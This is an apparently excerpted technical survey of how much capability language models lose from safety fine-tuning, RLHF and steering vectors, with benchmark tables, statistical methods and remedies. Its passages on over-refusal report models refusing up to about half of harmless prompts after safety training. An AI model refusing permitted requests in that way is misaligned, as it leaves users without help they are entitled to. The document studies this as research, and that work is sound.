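Two random directions are as likely to form an acute angle as an obtuse one, so a safety shift would raise incidental capabilities as often as it lowers them. At a width of 4,096, a full-budget shift would change a typical incidental capability by about B/64, but the expected loss averaged over many such capabilities is zero. Greater width reduces the scatter between tasks and leaves this average unchanged, so a benchmark average could show no incidental loss at any model size even if the theory were correct.

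### Evidence on the predictions

Young reports no experiments. The paper lists earlier findings that fit the theory, including the success of methods that keep safety updates out of directions important to capability. It does not present them as evidence, because any model that moves smoothly from full conflict to independence would fit them too. No direct test of the frontier, the tax rate or the width formula seems to have appeared since.

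*SteerCheck* (2026) provides the closest evidence that sign matters. It compared 960 steering directions at the same KL budget and found a rank correlation of 0.785 between a direction's effect and its cosine with an original steering vector. Reversing the vector reversed the effect. This supports using signed angles at a fixed divergence, although *SteerCheck* measured the vector's intended effect rather than a side effect on capability.

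The same data fit a linear theory less well. Directions at right angles to the original had about a quarter of its effect, and directions with a cosine of 0.3 had about 70 percent. If the effect were proportional to the cosine, these figures would be 0 and 30 percent. The directions come from three families that differ in other ways, which may partly explain the nonlinearity.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines the opposite trade, in which harmless fine-tuning for usefulness damages safety. It ranks training examples by how strongly their gradients conflict with safety. Attacks on one model succeeded 83 percent of the time after it was trained on 100 random examples, and 54 percent of the time after it was trained on the 100 examples with the least conflict. The rate stayed above 52 percent in every condition. The angle between gradients affected the size of the safety loss, but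 avoiding conflict fell far short of preventing it. These angles are between weight updates rather than activation directions, and the damage may be too large for a theory of small shifts to apply.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) claims that the alignment tax largely disappears once model width is taken into account. In the Pythia family, the correlation between benchmark scores changes from −0.99 to +0.96 when the scores are divided by width. This is weak evidence, because dividing two bounded scores by the same widely varying number can make them rise and fall together whatever their real relationship. The comparison also doesn't involve Young's angles.

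A proper test would apply the same safety intervention and benchmarks to many model sizes from one family. Few existing datasets allow this. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), most related studies compare two to five sizes or mix model families, many stop at 70 billion parameters, and their definitions of safety differ.

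## Measuring the cost of RLHF and safety fine-tuning

The forecasts in the last section leave out how weight updates affect a model's responses to unrelated prompts, so measuring how much capability the model actually loses requires testing it before and after training.

### Comparing a model before and after

1. Save a copy of the model from just before the intervention.
2. Choose the benchmarks before seeing any results. They should cover knowledge, mathematics, programming, instruction following and other languages.
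3. Run both models with the same prompts, chat template, temperature, token limit and method of extracting answers.
4. Record, for each question, whether each model got it right.
5. Subtract question by question, then average.

A mismatch in step 3 can produce a larger difference in scores than the tax itself. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) both tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any safety training, on 500 problems from the same mathematics benchmark. The model scored 67.4 percent in the first paper, which asked for step-by-step solutions with the final answer in a fixed format, and 19.2 percent in the second, which used a standard testing program with another model as the grader.

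The comparison measures every effect of the training stage, including those unrelated to safety. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained models on legal material and, separately, on the same amount of general instruction data. The general data caused at least as much forgetting overall. To attribute a loss to the safety content, a developer therefore needs a control, a second copy of the model trained for the same number of steps on ordinary data.

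Some interventions leave no earlier version of the model to use as a baseline. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed the data a model first learns from, so it had to compare separately trained models. The models trained on the alignment data scored 2 to 4 points lower on average, but the order of the training data also differed for some of them, which may explain part of the gap.

### How small a tax a benchmark can detect

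Suppose a model answers 70 percent of 1,000 questions correctly. The standard error of that score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000) = 0.0145, or 1.4 points. If the steered model answered a different 1,000 questions, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of 2.0 points and would need to exceed about 4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A test would detect a true drop in accuracy of exactly 4 points only half the time. The true drop would have to be about 5.7 points for the test to detect it four times in five.

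Giving both models the same questions removes much of this noise, because only the questions whose outcome changes matter. If b of n questions go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, then

tax = (b − c)/n, with standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If, out of 1,000 questions, a model gets 60 wrong that it got right before fine-tuning and 40 right that it got wrong before, the tax is 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.0. The table gives the smallest tax that a test would detect 80 percent of the time, assuming 70 percent accuracy and, for the paired test, that the outcome changes on 10 percent of the questions.

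| Benchmark | Questions | Separate questions | Same questions, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 12.9 points | 6.3 points |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| The example above | 1,000 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| MMLU (multiple choice, many subjects) | 14,042 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

AIME24, a mathematics competition used in many of these papers, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its smallest model went from 30.0 to 33.3 percent on AIME24 after safety training, a gain of one problem.

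At temperatures above zero, even an unchanged model gets different questions right on different runs. Running the reference model twice shows how much of b and c comes from this sampling variation. Training runs also vary randomly, and adding more questions doesn't average that variation out, so Cai and colleagues repeated each training run with three random seeds.

Some definitions of the tax bias it upward. Sun and colleagues set the tax to zero whenever the score rises, and Cai and colleagues do the same in their cost ratio. Random gains therefore can't offset random drops when results are averaged. With a standard error of 2.0 points and no real change, the average measured tax would be 0.8 points.

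Averaging over benchmarks can understate the capability cost. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) fine-tuned four models for safety and describes most of the changes in their scores as slight. For Gemma-2-2B, the average over five benchmarks rose by 0.7 points. But that average includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods and is arguably a target of alignment. The TruthfulQA score rose by 9.1 points, while the other four fell by 1.4 on average. MMLU scores fell by 1.8 points on Gemma and 3.2 on Llama-3.2-3B. On the full test, drops of that size are well outside the sampling error.

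### Lost and suppressed abilities

After safety training, a model may get a question wrong because it can no longer solve the problem, or because it refused, put the answer where the grading program couldn't find it, ran out of tokens, or skipped the working. Sorting the newly failed questions into these groups is tedious but inexpensive. The next check is to add a few solved examples to the prompt for both the original and the safety-trained model. Suppose accuracy falls from 70 to 60 percent without examples, but the models score 71 and 70 percent with four examples. Nine of the ten points lost then came from how the model responds by default. Users who ask a question without examples still get the lower accuracy, but a better prompt can recover those nine points.

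Cai and colleagues give a clear example of a model skipping its working after ordinary safety fine-tuning. Asked how many frogs two lakes have in total if one has 45 and the other has 20 percent fewer, the model wrote only "66", with no calculation. The correct answer is 81. The benchmark scores are consistent with skipped working. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 91.0 to 24.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that need several steps, but only from 68.6 to 67.8 percent on MMLU, where it had to output a single letter, so it seems to have kept its knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B did worse, losing 13 points on MMLU as well as 67 on GSM8K.

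Ordinary benchmarks contain few questions that look dangerous, so they tend to miss over-refusal. Xie and colleagues used XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, like "how do I kill a process". Their reasoning model answered all of these prompts before safety training and between 49 and 81 percent afterwards, depending on the training data. Sun and colleagues measured false refusals at 5 percent before training and 48 percent after their basic method. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced the rate to 22 percent, while safety on two benchmarks fell from 99 to 96 percent.

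*CapTrack* organizes 28 benchmarks around a similar distinction between what a model can do with ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows formats and instructions. Thede and colleagues applied it to legal and medical fine-tuning rather than safety training, but their results show what a narrow suite would miss. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4 percent on a knowledge test but lost 16.4 percent on multilingual tasks, relative to its original scores. Llama models lost 13.5 percent of their original score on instruction following after fine-tuning on example answers, and a further round of DPO reduced the loss to 1.7 percent. The quick recovery suggests that the ability had been suppressed.

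### Early measurements of RLHF

The "minimal regressions" of InstructGPT were what remained after a repair. Ouyang and colleagues had found that RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several public benchmarks. Raising the penalty strength did not fix this, but mixing pretraining text into the training largely did. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the combined objective, which in the notation used here is

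average reward − λ × KL(steered || reference) + γ × (average log-probability of pretraining text)

Maximizing the last term is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL from the distribution of pretraining text to the steered model. Both added terms therefore keep the model close to a reference distribution, but the λ term does so only on the prompts used in RLHF, while pretraining text covers a far wider range. This is probably why a larger λ didn't help, and it counts against trying to protect capability by tightening a budget measured on training prompts.

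A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the tax depends on model size. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters and averaged their scores on seven benchmarks. Small models suffered "severe 'alignment taxes'". The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved when the prompt contained no examples and stayed level when it contained a few. Askell and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with their prompt.

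The reference was a raw pretrained model, which may not treat a bare question as something to answer. Both RLHF and a few examples in the prompt teach it to do so. The gain without examples therefore looks like better use of abilities the model already had. The comparison with examples, where scores were level, is the fairer measure of the tax, which was about zero.

In 2023 Lin and colleagues studied the trade-off more systematically by plotting reward against forgetting for OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), they found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Of the remedies they tried, averaging the weights of the models from before and after fine-tuning worked best, but it did not eliminate the losses.

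### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering were much more fragile. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on an ordinary Qwen model, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They compared two datasets: DirectRefusal, which puts a short fixed thought before each refusal, and SafeChain, in which the model reasons at length before responding. They measured harmfulness as the percentage of 1,000 dangerous prompts that got a harmful answer.

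| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal made the model very safe but worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training. Some of the reasoning loss may be suppression, because a thousand examples of very short thinking could teach a model to think briefly about everything. Comparing the lengths of the model's solutions before and after the safety training would be a simple test.

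Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their results on other models were less consistent. Training on SafeChain lowered the reasoning model LIMO's GPQA score by 8 points without making it safer, as harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model lost only 1 point, or two questions. SafeChain's text came from another DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues guessed that training on text close to a model's own style does less damage, though in this case it also improved safety less.

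Xie and colleagues tested that idea by having the smaller s1.1-7B rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training it on them. With the R1-ACT dataset, training on the original wording lowered average reasoning accuracy from 57.8 to 21.1 percent, while training on the rewritten version lowered it to 42.3 percent. The average safety score was 98.4 percent in both cases, with identical scores on each of the three benchmarks. With DirectRefusal, rewriting the examples led to accuracy 30 points higher and safety 3 points lower than the original wording did. With STAR-1, accuracy was only 3 points higher. A plausible explanation is that training on text to which the model already assigns high probability produces smaller weight updates.

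### Weight averaging and replay

To average weights, a developer takes every number in the two models and sets

new weight = (1 − a) × reference weight + a × steered weight

for some a between 0 and 1. If safety rose in proportion to the distance moved and capability fell with its square, going halfway would keep half the safety gain at a quarter of the cost. Real results are less generous. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* compared several remedies while fine-tuning two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 safety examples. Averaging its four safety and six capability benchmarks separately gives these changes for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

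| Method | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | +29.7 | −3.3 |
| Weight averaging | +17.8 | −1.5 |
| LoRA (training only small add-on matrices) | +32.3 | −4.5 |
| Replay of 10,000 general examples | +12.6 | −4.9 |
| Gradient projection | +27.4 | −1.2 |

Weight averaging kept 60 percent of the safety gain and 45 percent of the capability loss. That is a slightly better trade-off than plain fine-tuning, but mostly it amounts to a smaller intervention. Thede and colleagues likewise found that, for both weight averaging and LoRA, settings that reduced forgetting also reduced learning.

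Replay mixes general data into safety training so that the model is penalized for forgetting it. It did badly here, though it had worked for InstructGPT. The general examples diluted the safety data and lowered some capability scores further than safety training alone had. One difference is that InstructGPT replayed the kind of text the model had originally learned from, while these examples were instruction answers written by other models. Given the rewriting experiment, that difference could matter a good deal.

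The paper's summary figure, an "average gain", is hard to use as a measure of tax because it averages ten percentage changes that cover both safety and capability. For plain fine-tuning of Qwen, the average gain is 33.9%, and 30 points of that come from a single safety benchmark that rose from 16.0 to 64.2.

### Gradient projection

Each training step moves the weights along a safety gradient, g_s, the direction that improves safety fastest. Let g_r be the direction that improves a capability fastest, estimated from a few hundred examples. If the two have a negative inner product, a safety step lowers the capability. The simplest repair removes the conflicting part:

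new g_s = g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) × g_r, whenever g_s · g_r < 0

For example, take g_s = (1, −0.5) and g_r = (0, 1). The inner product is −0.5, and the corrected step is (1, 0), which keeps all the progress on safety that doesn't reduce the capability. Sun and colleagues use this rule. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* removes the component along g_r whatever its sign, so it also discards capability improvements that safety training would have produced as a side effect.

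Both versions guarantee only that capability doesn't fall to first order (that is, for very small steps), and only for the capabilities whose gradients the developer measured. In one test on Qwen, DPO cut accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, from 3.3 to 1.6 percent. Accuracy was 1.9 percent when the method protected a "helpfulness" direction and 3.2 percent when it protected a "truthfulness" direction. The gradients become outdated during training, and without regular re-estimation accuracy stayed at 1.5 percent. The method took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain fine-tuning and 4 hours 5 minutes for replay.

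The largest recorded reduction in capability loss comes from Cai and colleagues' experiments, where Llama-3.1-8B lost 29.3 points of average capability under plain fine-tuning and 6.4 with projection, for nearly the same safety. Sun and colleagues combined projection with mixed data and scaled the recipe up to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. They say that projection effectively eliminates the safety tax. Their average scores barely change, but the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent on a programming benchmark. Their test of projection alone is also weak, because removing it lowered the MATH-500 score by 2.5 points, which is within sampling error unless the answers were paired.

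### Choosing what to train, and on what

Cai and colleagues also examined where in the network the capability loss occurs, looking at attention heads, the units that control which earlier words the model draws on. For each head, they multiplied how far the safety and capability gradients point in opposite directions by how much switching the head off hurts capability relative to safety. They then trained only a quarter of the heads.

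| Heads trained (Llama-3.1-8B) | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 |
| Quarter with the highest conflict | 56.0 | 91.8 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 |
| Quarter with the lowest conflict | 61.3 | 92.6 |

Most of the recovery came from training fewer heads. Training a random quarter, with no diagnosis, recovers 21 of the 25 points, and on Qwen and Mistral, choosing the low-conflict heads beat a random choice by only 2 to 3 points of capability. These results complicate the paper's account, which attributes the loss mainly to a small group of high-conflict heads. The diagnosis is better at identifying heads to avoid. On Qwen, training the high-conflict quarter left capability 16 points lower than training a random quarter.

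In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of answers, one more harmless than the other. They measured alignment by how often the model assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in new pairs.

| Training data | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +8.7 | −5.4 |
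| Random 5 percent | +7.0 | −1.1 |
| Selected 5 percent | +10.8 | −0.9 |

Training on a random twentieth of the data removed four fifths of the capability loss and kept four fifths of the alignment gain. Selecting the data with BALIGN instead mainly improved alignment and did less to preserve capability. BALIGN avoids pairs where the model already strongly favours one answer, pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, and pairs whose vocabulary resembles general benchmark questions. The first criterion matters most for forgetting. When Kim and colleagues split their data into fifths by that criterion alone and trained on each, the least risky fifth reduced capability by 0.08 points and the riskiest by 3.48. The riskiest fifth also produced about half as much alignment gain. *DOG-DPO* (2026) likewise kept most of the safety gain with 11.6 percent of the pairs.

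Safety fine-tuning on a very small dataset can make a model answer fewer harmless prompts. Xie and colleagues found that training their model on ten STAR-1 examples made it almost as safe as training it on a thousand (98.2 against 98.4 percent). But the model trained on ten examples answered only 30 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 49 percent for the model trained on a thousand.

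### The same safety gain at different costs

Comparing runs with similar safety gains shows how much the capability loss depends on the method. All figures are percentage-point changes from the same starting model.

| Model and source | Costlier run: safety / capability | Cheaper run: safety / capability |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, Xie and colleagues | Original wording: +60.1 / −36.7 | Rewritten by the model: +60.1 / −15.5 |
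| Llama-3.1-8B, Cai and colleagues | Plain: +23.4 / −29.3 | Projection: +22.5 / −6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* | Plain: +17.2 / −2.3 | Projection: +17.4 / −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Kim and colleagues | All pairs: +8.7 / −5.4 | Selected 5 percent: +10.8 / −0.9 |

The second and third rows start from the same model, and both teams used 10,000 safety examples, yet plain fine-tuning lowered capability scores by 29.3 points in one and 2.3 in the other. The teams used different data and settings, and also different tests. Half of Cai and colleagues' capability benchmarks require worked mathematics, where the model's scores collapsed. The other suite had no such benchmarks, so it might have missed a similar collapse.

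A measured tax is therefore the capability loss from one training recipe, and only an upper limit on the loss that the safety gain requires. How this bears on a divergence budget depends on why some runs lost less capability than others. They may have changed the model's answers to benchmark questions less, in which case K on those questions could have predicted the smaller loss. Or they may have moved the model just as far in a less harmful direction, in which case K would have missed the difference. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring K for both runs, in addition to their safety and capability scores.

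## Measuring the cost of steering vectors

An engineer can turn a steering vector up, down or off while the model runs. This makes the loss of capability from steering easier to study than the loss from fine-tuning, because one experiment can cover a range of strengths.

### Building and adding the vector

The usual recipe takes the difference between two averages. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, start from multiple-choice questions about a trait such as sycophancy, where one option shows the trait and the other shows its opposite. They run the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter appended, and record the activations at one layer, at the position of the letter. The steering vector is the average difference:

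v = average over questions of (activations with the trait's answer − activations with the opposite answer)

The question is identical in the two runs, so most of its influence on the activations cancels. To steer the model, they replace the activations h at that layer with

h + s × v

where s is the strength. At s = 0 the model is the reference model, and a negative s pushes it away from the trait.

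A strength of s = 1 here means one average difference, but other methods use other units. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested strengths from 0.04 for one method to 1,100 for another. Like the penalty strength in RLHF, s can be used to compare the sizes of interventions only when the method stays the same.

### Divergence and strength

Fix the text so far, and let p_s(y) be the probability of the next token y at strength s. At low strength, each log-probability shifts in proportion to s:

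ln p_s(y) ≈ ln p_0(y) + s × g(y)

where g(y) is the rate of change for that token. KL divergence is zero at s = 0 and never negative, so it has a minimum there and its expansion in s has no linear term. The first term that remains is

KL ≈ ½ s² × (variance of g under the reference model)

Doubling the strength therefore quadruples the divergence, in either direction of KL. This is the earlier approximation ½δᵀFδ, with δ = sv. It depends on the model responding in proportion to the strength. Li and Kasneci (2026) say in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* that this is approximately true when the strength is small.

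In the running example, the reference model refuses 10 percent of the time. If each unit of strength adds 1 to the log-odds of refusing, the variance of g is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

| Strength | Refusal rate | Reverse KL (nats) | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 0.00047 | 0.00045 |
| 0.2 | 11.9% | 0.0020 | 0.0018 |
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.073 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 45.1% | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 85.8% | 1.58 | 0.72 |
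| 8 | 99.7% | 2.28 | 2.88 |

Raising the steering strength from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the divergence by 4.2. Raising it from 1 to 2 multiplies the divergence by 5.6, because steering shifts the model more when it is near an even split between answering and refusing than when it almost always answers. Raising it from 4 to 8 multiplies the divergence by only 1.4, because the model already refuses most of the time and the divergence can't exceed 2.30 nats.

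In a real network, the log-odds also stop rising linearly with the strength. Most language models rescale the activations to a standard size before each layer. A very large vector makes up nearly all of the rescaled activations, so the later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the user asked. Steering can also change the length of answers, and every extra token can add to the divergence per answer. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026), answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 as the strength of a compassion vector increased.

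At low strength the intended effect grows in proportion to s, whereas KL grows with s². Capability can change in both ways at once:

change in capability ≈ a × s + b × s²

Only the first term changes sign when the engineer reverses the vector, so testing the model at both +s and −s separates the two terms. Half the difference between the two measured changes is the first term, and half their sum is the second. If the second term dominates, the loss grows in proportion to KL, and a divergence budget might predict it.

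### Sweeping the strength

1. Choose a range of strengths, including zero and some negative values, that ends where the text breaks down.
2. At each strength, measure the intended effect on prompts where the behaviour can appear.
3. At each strength, run the capability benchmarks and any other tests of side effects, always on the same questions, and compute the KL divergence on those questions.
4. Plot each side effect against the intended effect.
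5. Compare methods where their intended effects are equal.

Plotting capability loss against the intended effect makes it possible to compare methods whose strengths are measured in different units. It also prevents a weak method from looking safe just because it does little. Steering along a random direction is a useful control because it shows how much of the damage comes simply from disturbing the activations.

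The same plot should include prompting, because if a sentence of instructions produces the same behaviour with less loss of capability, there is little reason to use the vector. The engineer can measure the KL divergence for prompting too, by scoring the same answers with and without the instructions.

### SteerScope

SteerScope, by Yang and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of this kind. They tested 23 methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. Nineteen methods act on activations, two use prompting and two use fine-tuning. The task was to make the model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. They tested most methods on 500 concepts.

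There are 15 metrics. One is the intended effect, a score from 0 to 2 that GPT-4o-mini gives for how clearly the concept appears. Eleven measure side effects:

- relevance to the request and fluency, both scored from 0 to 2 by the same judge
- accuracy on MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH and IFEval (instruction following)
- truthfulness, two measures of social bias, the success rate of harmful requests and the rate of false refusals

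The last three cover how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much the choice of examples matters.

For each side-effect metric, Yang and colleagues measure the change from zero steering strength, counting a worsening as positive, and divide it by the width of the metric's scale (2 for the judged scores, 1 for the rest). They average this over concepts, then average the eleven results equally to get a composite score. A composite of 0.10 means the metrics worsened by an average of 10 percent of their range.

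On both models, no activation method had a stronger effect than prompting without also having a larger composite side effect. The best activation method was A-PSR, which adds a learned vector at every layer and varies its strength from token to token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. A separate test covered 50 concepts. DiffMean is the plain difference of averages, and a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the prompts for "Prompting".

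| Model | Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

DiffMean is worse than prompting in every column. A-PSR is harder to judge because it expresses the concept more strongly but also does more damage. RePS, which learns a vector from preferred and rejected answers, is easier to compare with prompting because their effects are nearly equal. On the smaller model, RePS raised the concept score by 0.92 points, close to prompting's 0.96, but lowered relevance by 0.48 points and fluency by 0.17.

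A careless prompt can also reduce relevance. When one fixed sentence told the larger model to mention the concept even if it made no sense, the model gained 1.45 points but lost 0.51 points of relevance, more than A-PSR lost for a similar gain. Some loss of relevance is inherent in the task, since the concept often has nothing to do with the request.

Feature steering did poorly. It takes its direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent activations as combinations of a few recognizable features. On the larger model, it raised the concept score by 0.20 points but lowered relevance by 0.30 and fluency by 0.23. Yang and colleagues also cite *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), a study of feature steering, as earlier evidence of a trade-off between capability and behaviour.

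Prompting's ranking doesn't depend much on weighting the metrics equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method beat prompting on both effect and composite. When the weights were drawn uniformly, no method did in 99.8 percent of draws for the smaller model and 99.9 percent for the larger. When nearly all the weight fell on a few metrics, those figures dropped to 89 and 92 percent. A developer who cares about a single benchmark might therefore find a vector that beats the prompt.

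However, the composite has a serious weakness as a measure of alignment tax because only four of its eleven parts are capability benchmarks. A model that lost 11 points on all four and changed nowhere else would score 0.04. The MATH questions also come from the easiest level, so they may miss damage to harder reasoning.

DiffMean's effect on the smaller model was almost the same in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English, but it did more damage to the output. Its average loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other four languages, and its loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. Testing only in English would have missed more than half of this damage. Prompting's loss of relevance rose from 0.11 to 0.20.

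### Studies that report little loss

Li and colleagues report that steering leaves general capabilities intact, with accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA (factual questions) typically changing by less than 5 points. They steered six models towards and away from three traits at a strength of 1.5. Their own MMLU scores are more mixed:

| Model | Unsteered | Lowest steered score | Highest steered score |
|---|---|---|---|
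| Qwen 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama 7B | 59.6 | 51.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 | 78.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 | 81.4 |

Gemma scored below the 25 percent expected from random guessing, so its unchanged score doesn't show whether steering reduced its capability. Qwen 7B's unsteered score is also odd. Cai and colleagues measured 68.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, but here it scored below a model half its size. Steering may have raised its score by changing how it formats answers. That leaves three Qwen models whose scores changed little and a Llama model that lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points in every setting.

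The TriviaQA results also need caution. Each of the four Qwen models has the same score, to a tenth of a point, in all six steered settings as it does without steering. The vectors were probably inactive during that test, since they moved MMLU scores by several points.

The team tested both signs, so their table also shows how much of each change depended on the sign. With a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, Llama lost 7.5 points at −1.5 and 7.3 points at +1.5. Nearly all of that loss did not depend on the sign, so KL might predict it. With a vector for self-awareness, Qwen 7B gained 12.3 points at −1.5 and lost 3.2 at +1.5, so most of the change depended on the sign. Yang and colleagues also found that some weak vectors improved MMLU scores, and that reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss.

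Herbster and colleagues worked with a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) telling it to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. They compared three ways of applying the same vector:

- The fixed method adds the same vector to every token.
- The target method first checks how far a token's activations point along the honest or compassionate direction. If the value is below a threshold, it moves the value to a set target. Otherwise it does nothing.
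- The mirror method uses the same threshold but pushes each token in proportion to how far below it the token lies.

Another language model rated honesty and compassion from 0 to 100. The unsteered model scored 24 for honesty and 25 for compassion under the hostile prompts, and 82.2 percent on MMLU.

| Vector | Method | Honesty or compassion | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Fixed | 75 | about −13 |
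| Honesty | Target | 77 | −16 |
| Honesty | Mirror | 62 | −3 |
| Compassion | Fixed | 78 | about −7 |
| Compassion | Target | 75 | −4 |
| Compassion | Mirror | 71 | 0 |

The mirror method appears to reduce capability very little, but it also had the weakest effect. For both vectors, the methods rank in the same order on intended effect and on MMLU loss, so the mirror method may lose less on MMLU partly because it steers less. MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, gives a fairer comparison because the fixed and mirror methods had similar effects on it. The fixed method raised the score from 53.6 to 77.1 percent, and the mirror method raised it to 75.5 percent. The mirror method's loss of 3 points instead of 13 therefore looks like a real improvement.

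The target method did badly on MMLU because its threshold did not exclude ordinary text. On this model, many tokens in exam questions fall near or below the honesty threshold, although nothing about them is dishonest. Suppose the threshold is 0, the target is 5, and the mirror method multiplies each shortfall by 8. The target method then moves a harmless token at −0.1 by 5.1, while the mirror method moves it by 0.8. On Qwen3.6-27B, the target method preserved capability under honesty steering, so an engineer has to check the threshold separately for each model.

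### Why the measurements disagree

Differences in steering strength explain some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues don't report the intended effect alongside their benchmark scores, so their small losses could reflect weak steering. For each method, Yang and colleagues chose the strength that gave the best combination of concept expression, relevance and fluency, and that strength may be far higher. Under the fixed method, Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU accuracy fell below 25 percent at the highest strengths of the compassion vector.

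The choice of layer also matters. Herbster and colleagues tried all 80 layers and chose layers 26 and 29, about a third of the way through the model. With strong fixed steering for compassion, coherence collapsed beyond layer 30. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for every single-layer method, which is 77 percent of the way through the smaller Gemma but 48 percent through the larger. Their results may understate what some methods could do at a better layer, and differences between their two models may not be due to model size.

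The tasks also conflict with ordinary work to different degrees. An honest model can still answer an exam question, but a model that must mention an unrelated concept has to depart from the request. MMLU can miss damage that accumulates in long text. For example, over ten turns of conversation with fixed steering toward compassion, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4 to 18 percent.

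The case for prompting still holds where a developer controls the prompt. With an honest system prompt and no steering, Llama-3.3-70B scored 93 for honesty, well above any steered result. Steering is more useful where someone else controls the prompt or where the misbehaviour comes from training.

### Forecasting side effects

Running a full sweep for every new vector takes a lot of compute. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied how much an engineer can learn about a vector's side effects before running the sweep. They first measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours, on three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They kept the steering strengths within a range where the text did not degenerate, and used another language model to score each behaviour from 1 to 4.

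Between a third and a half of the pairs showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects came from what the vectors represented, not just from disturbing the model. About 64 percent of the variation lay along one axis, from brief answers to elaborate ones. Almost any steering vector may therefore change how much the model explains, which could affect scores on multi-step problems.

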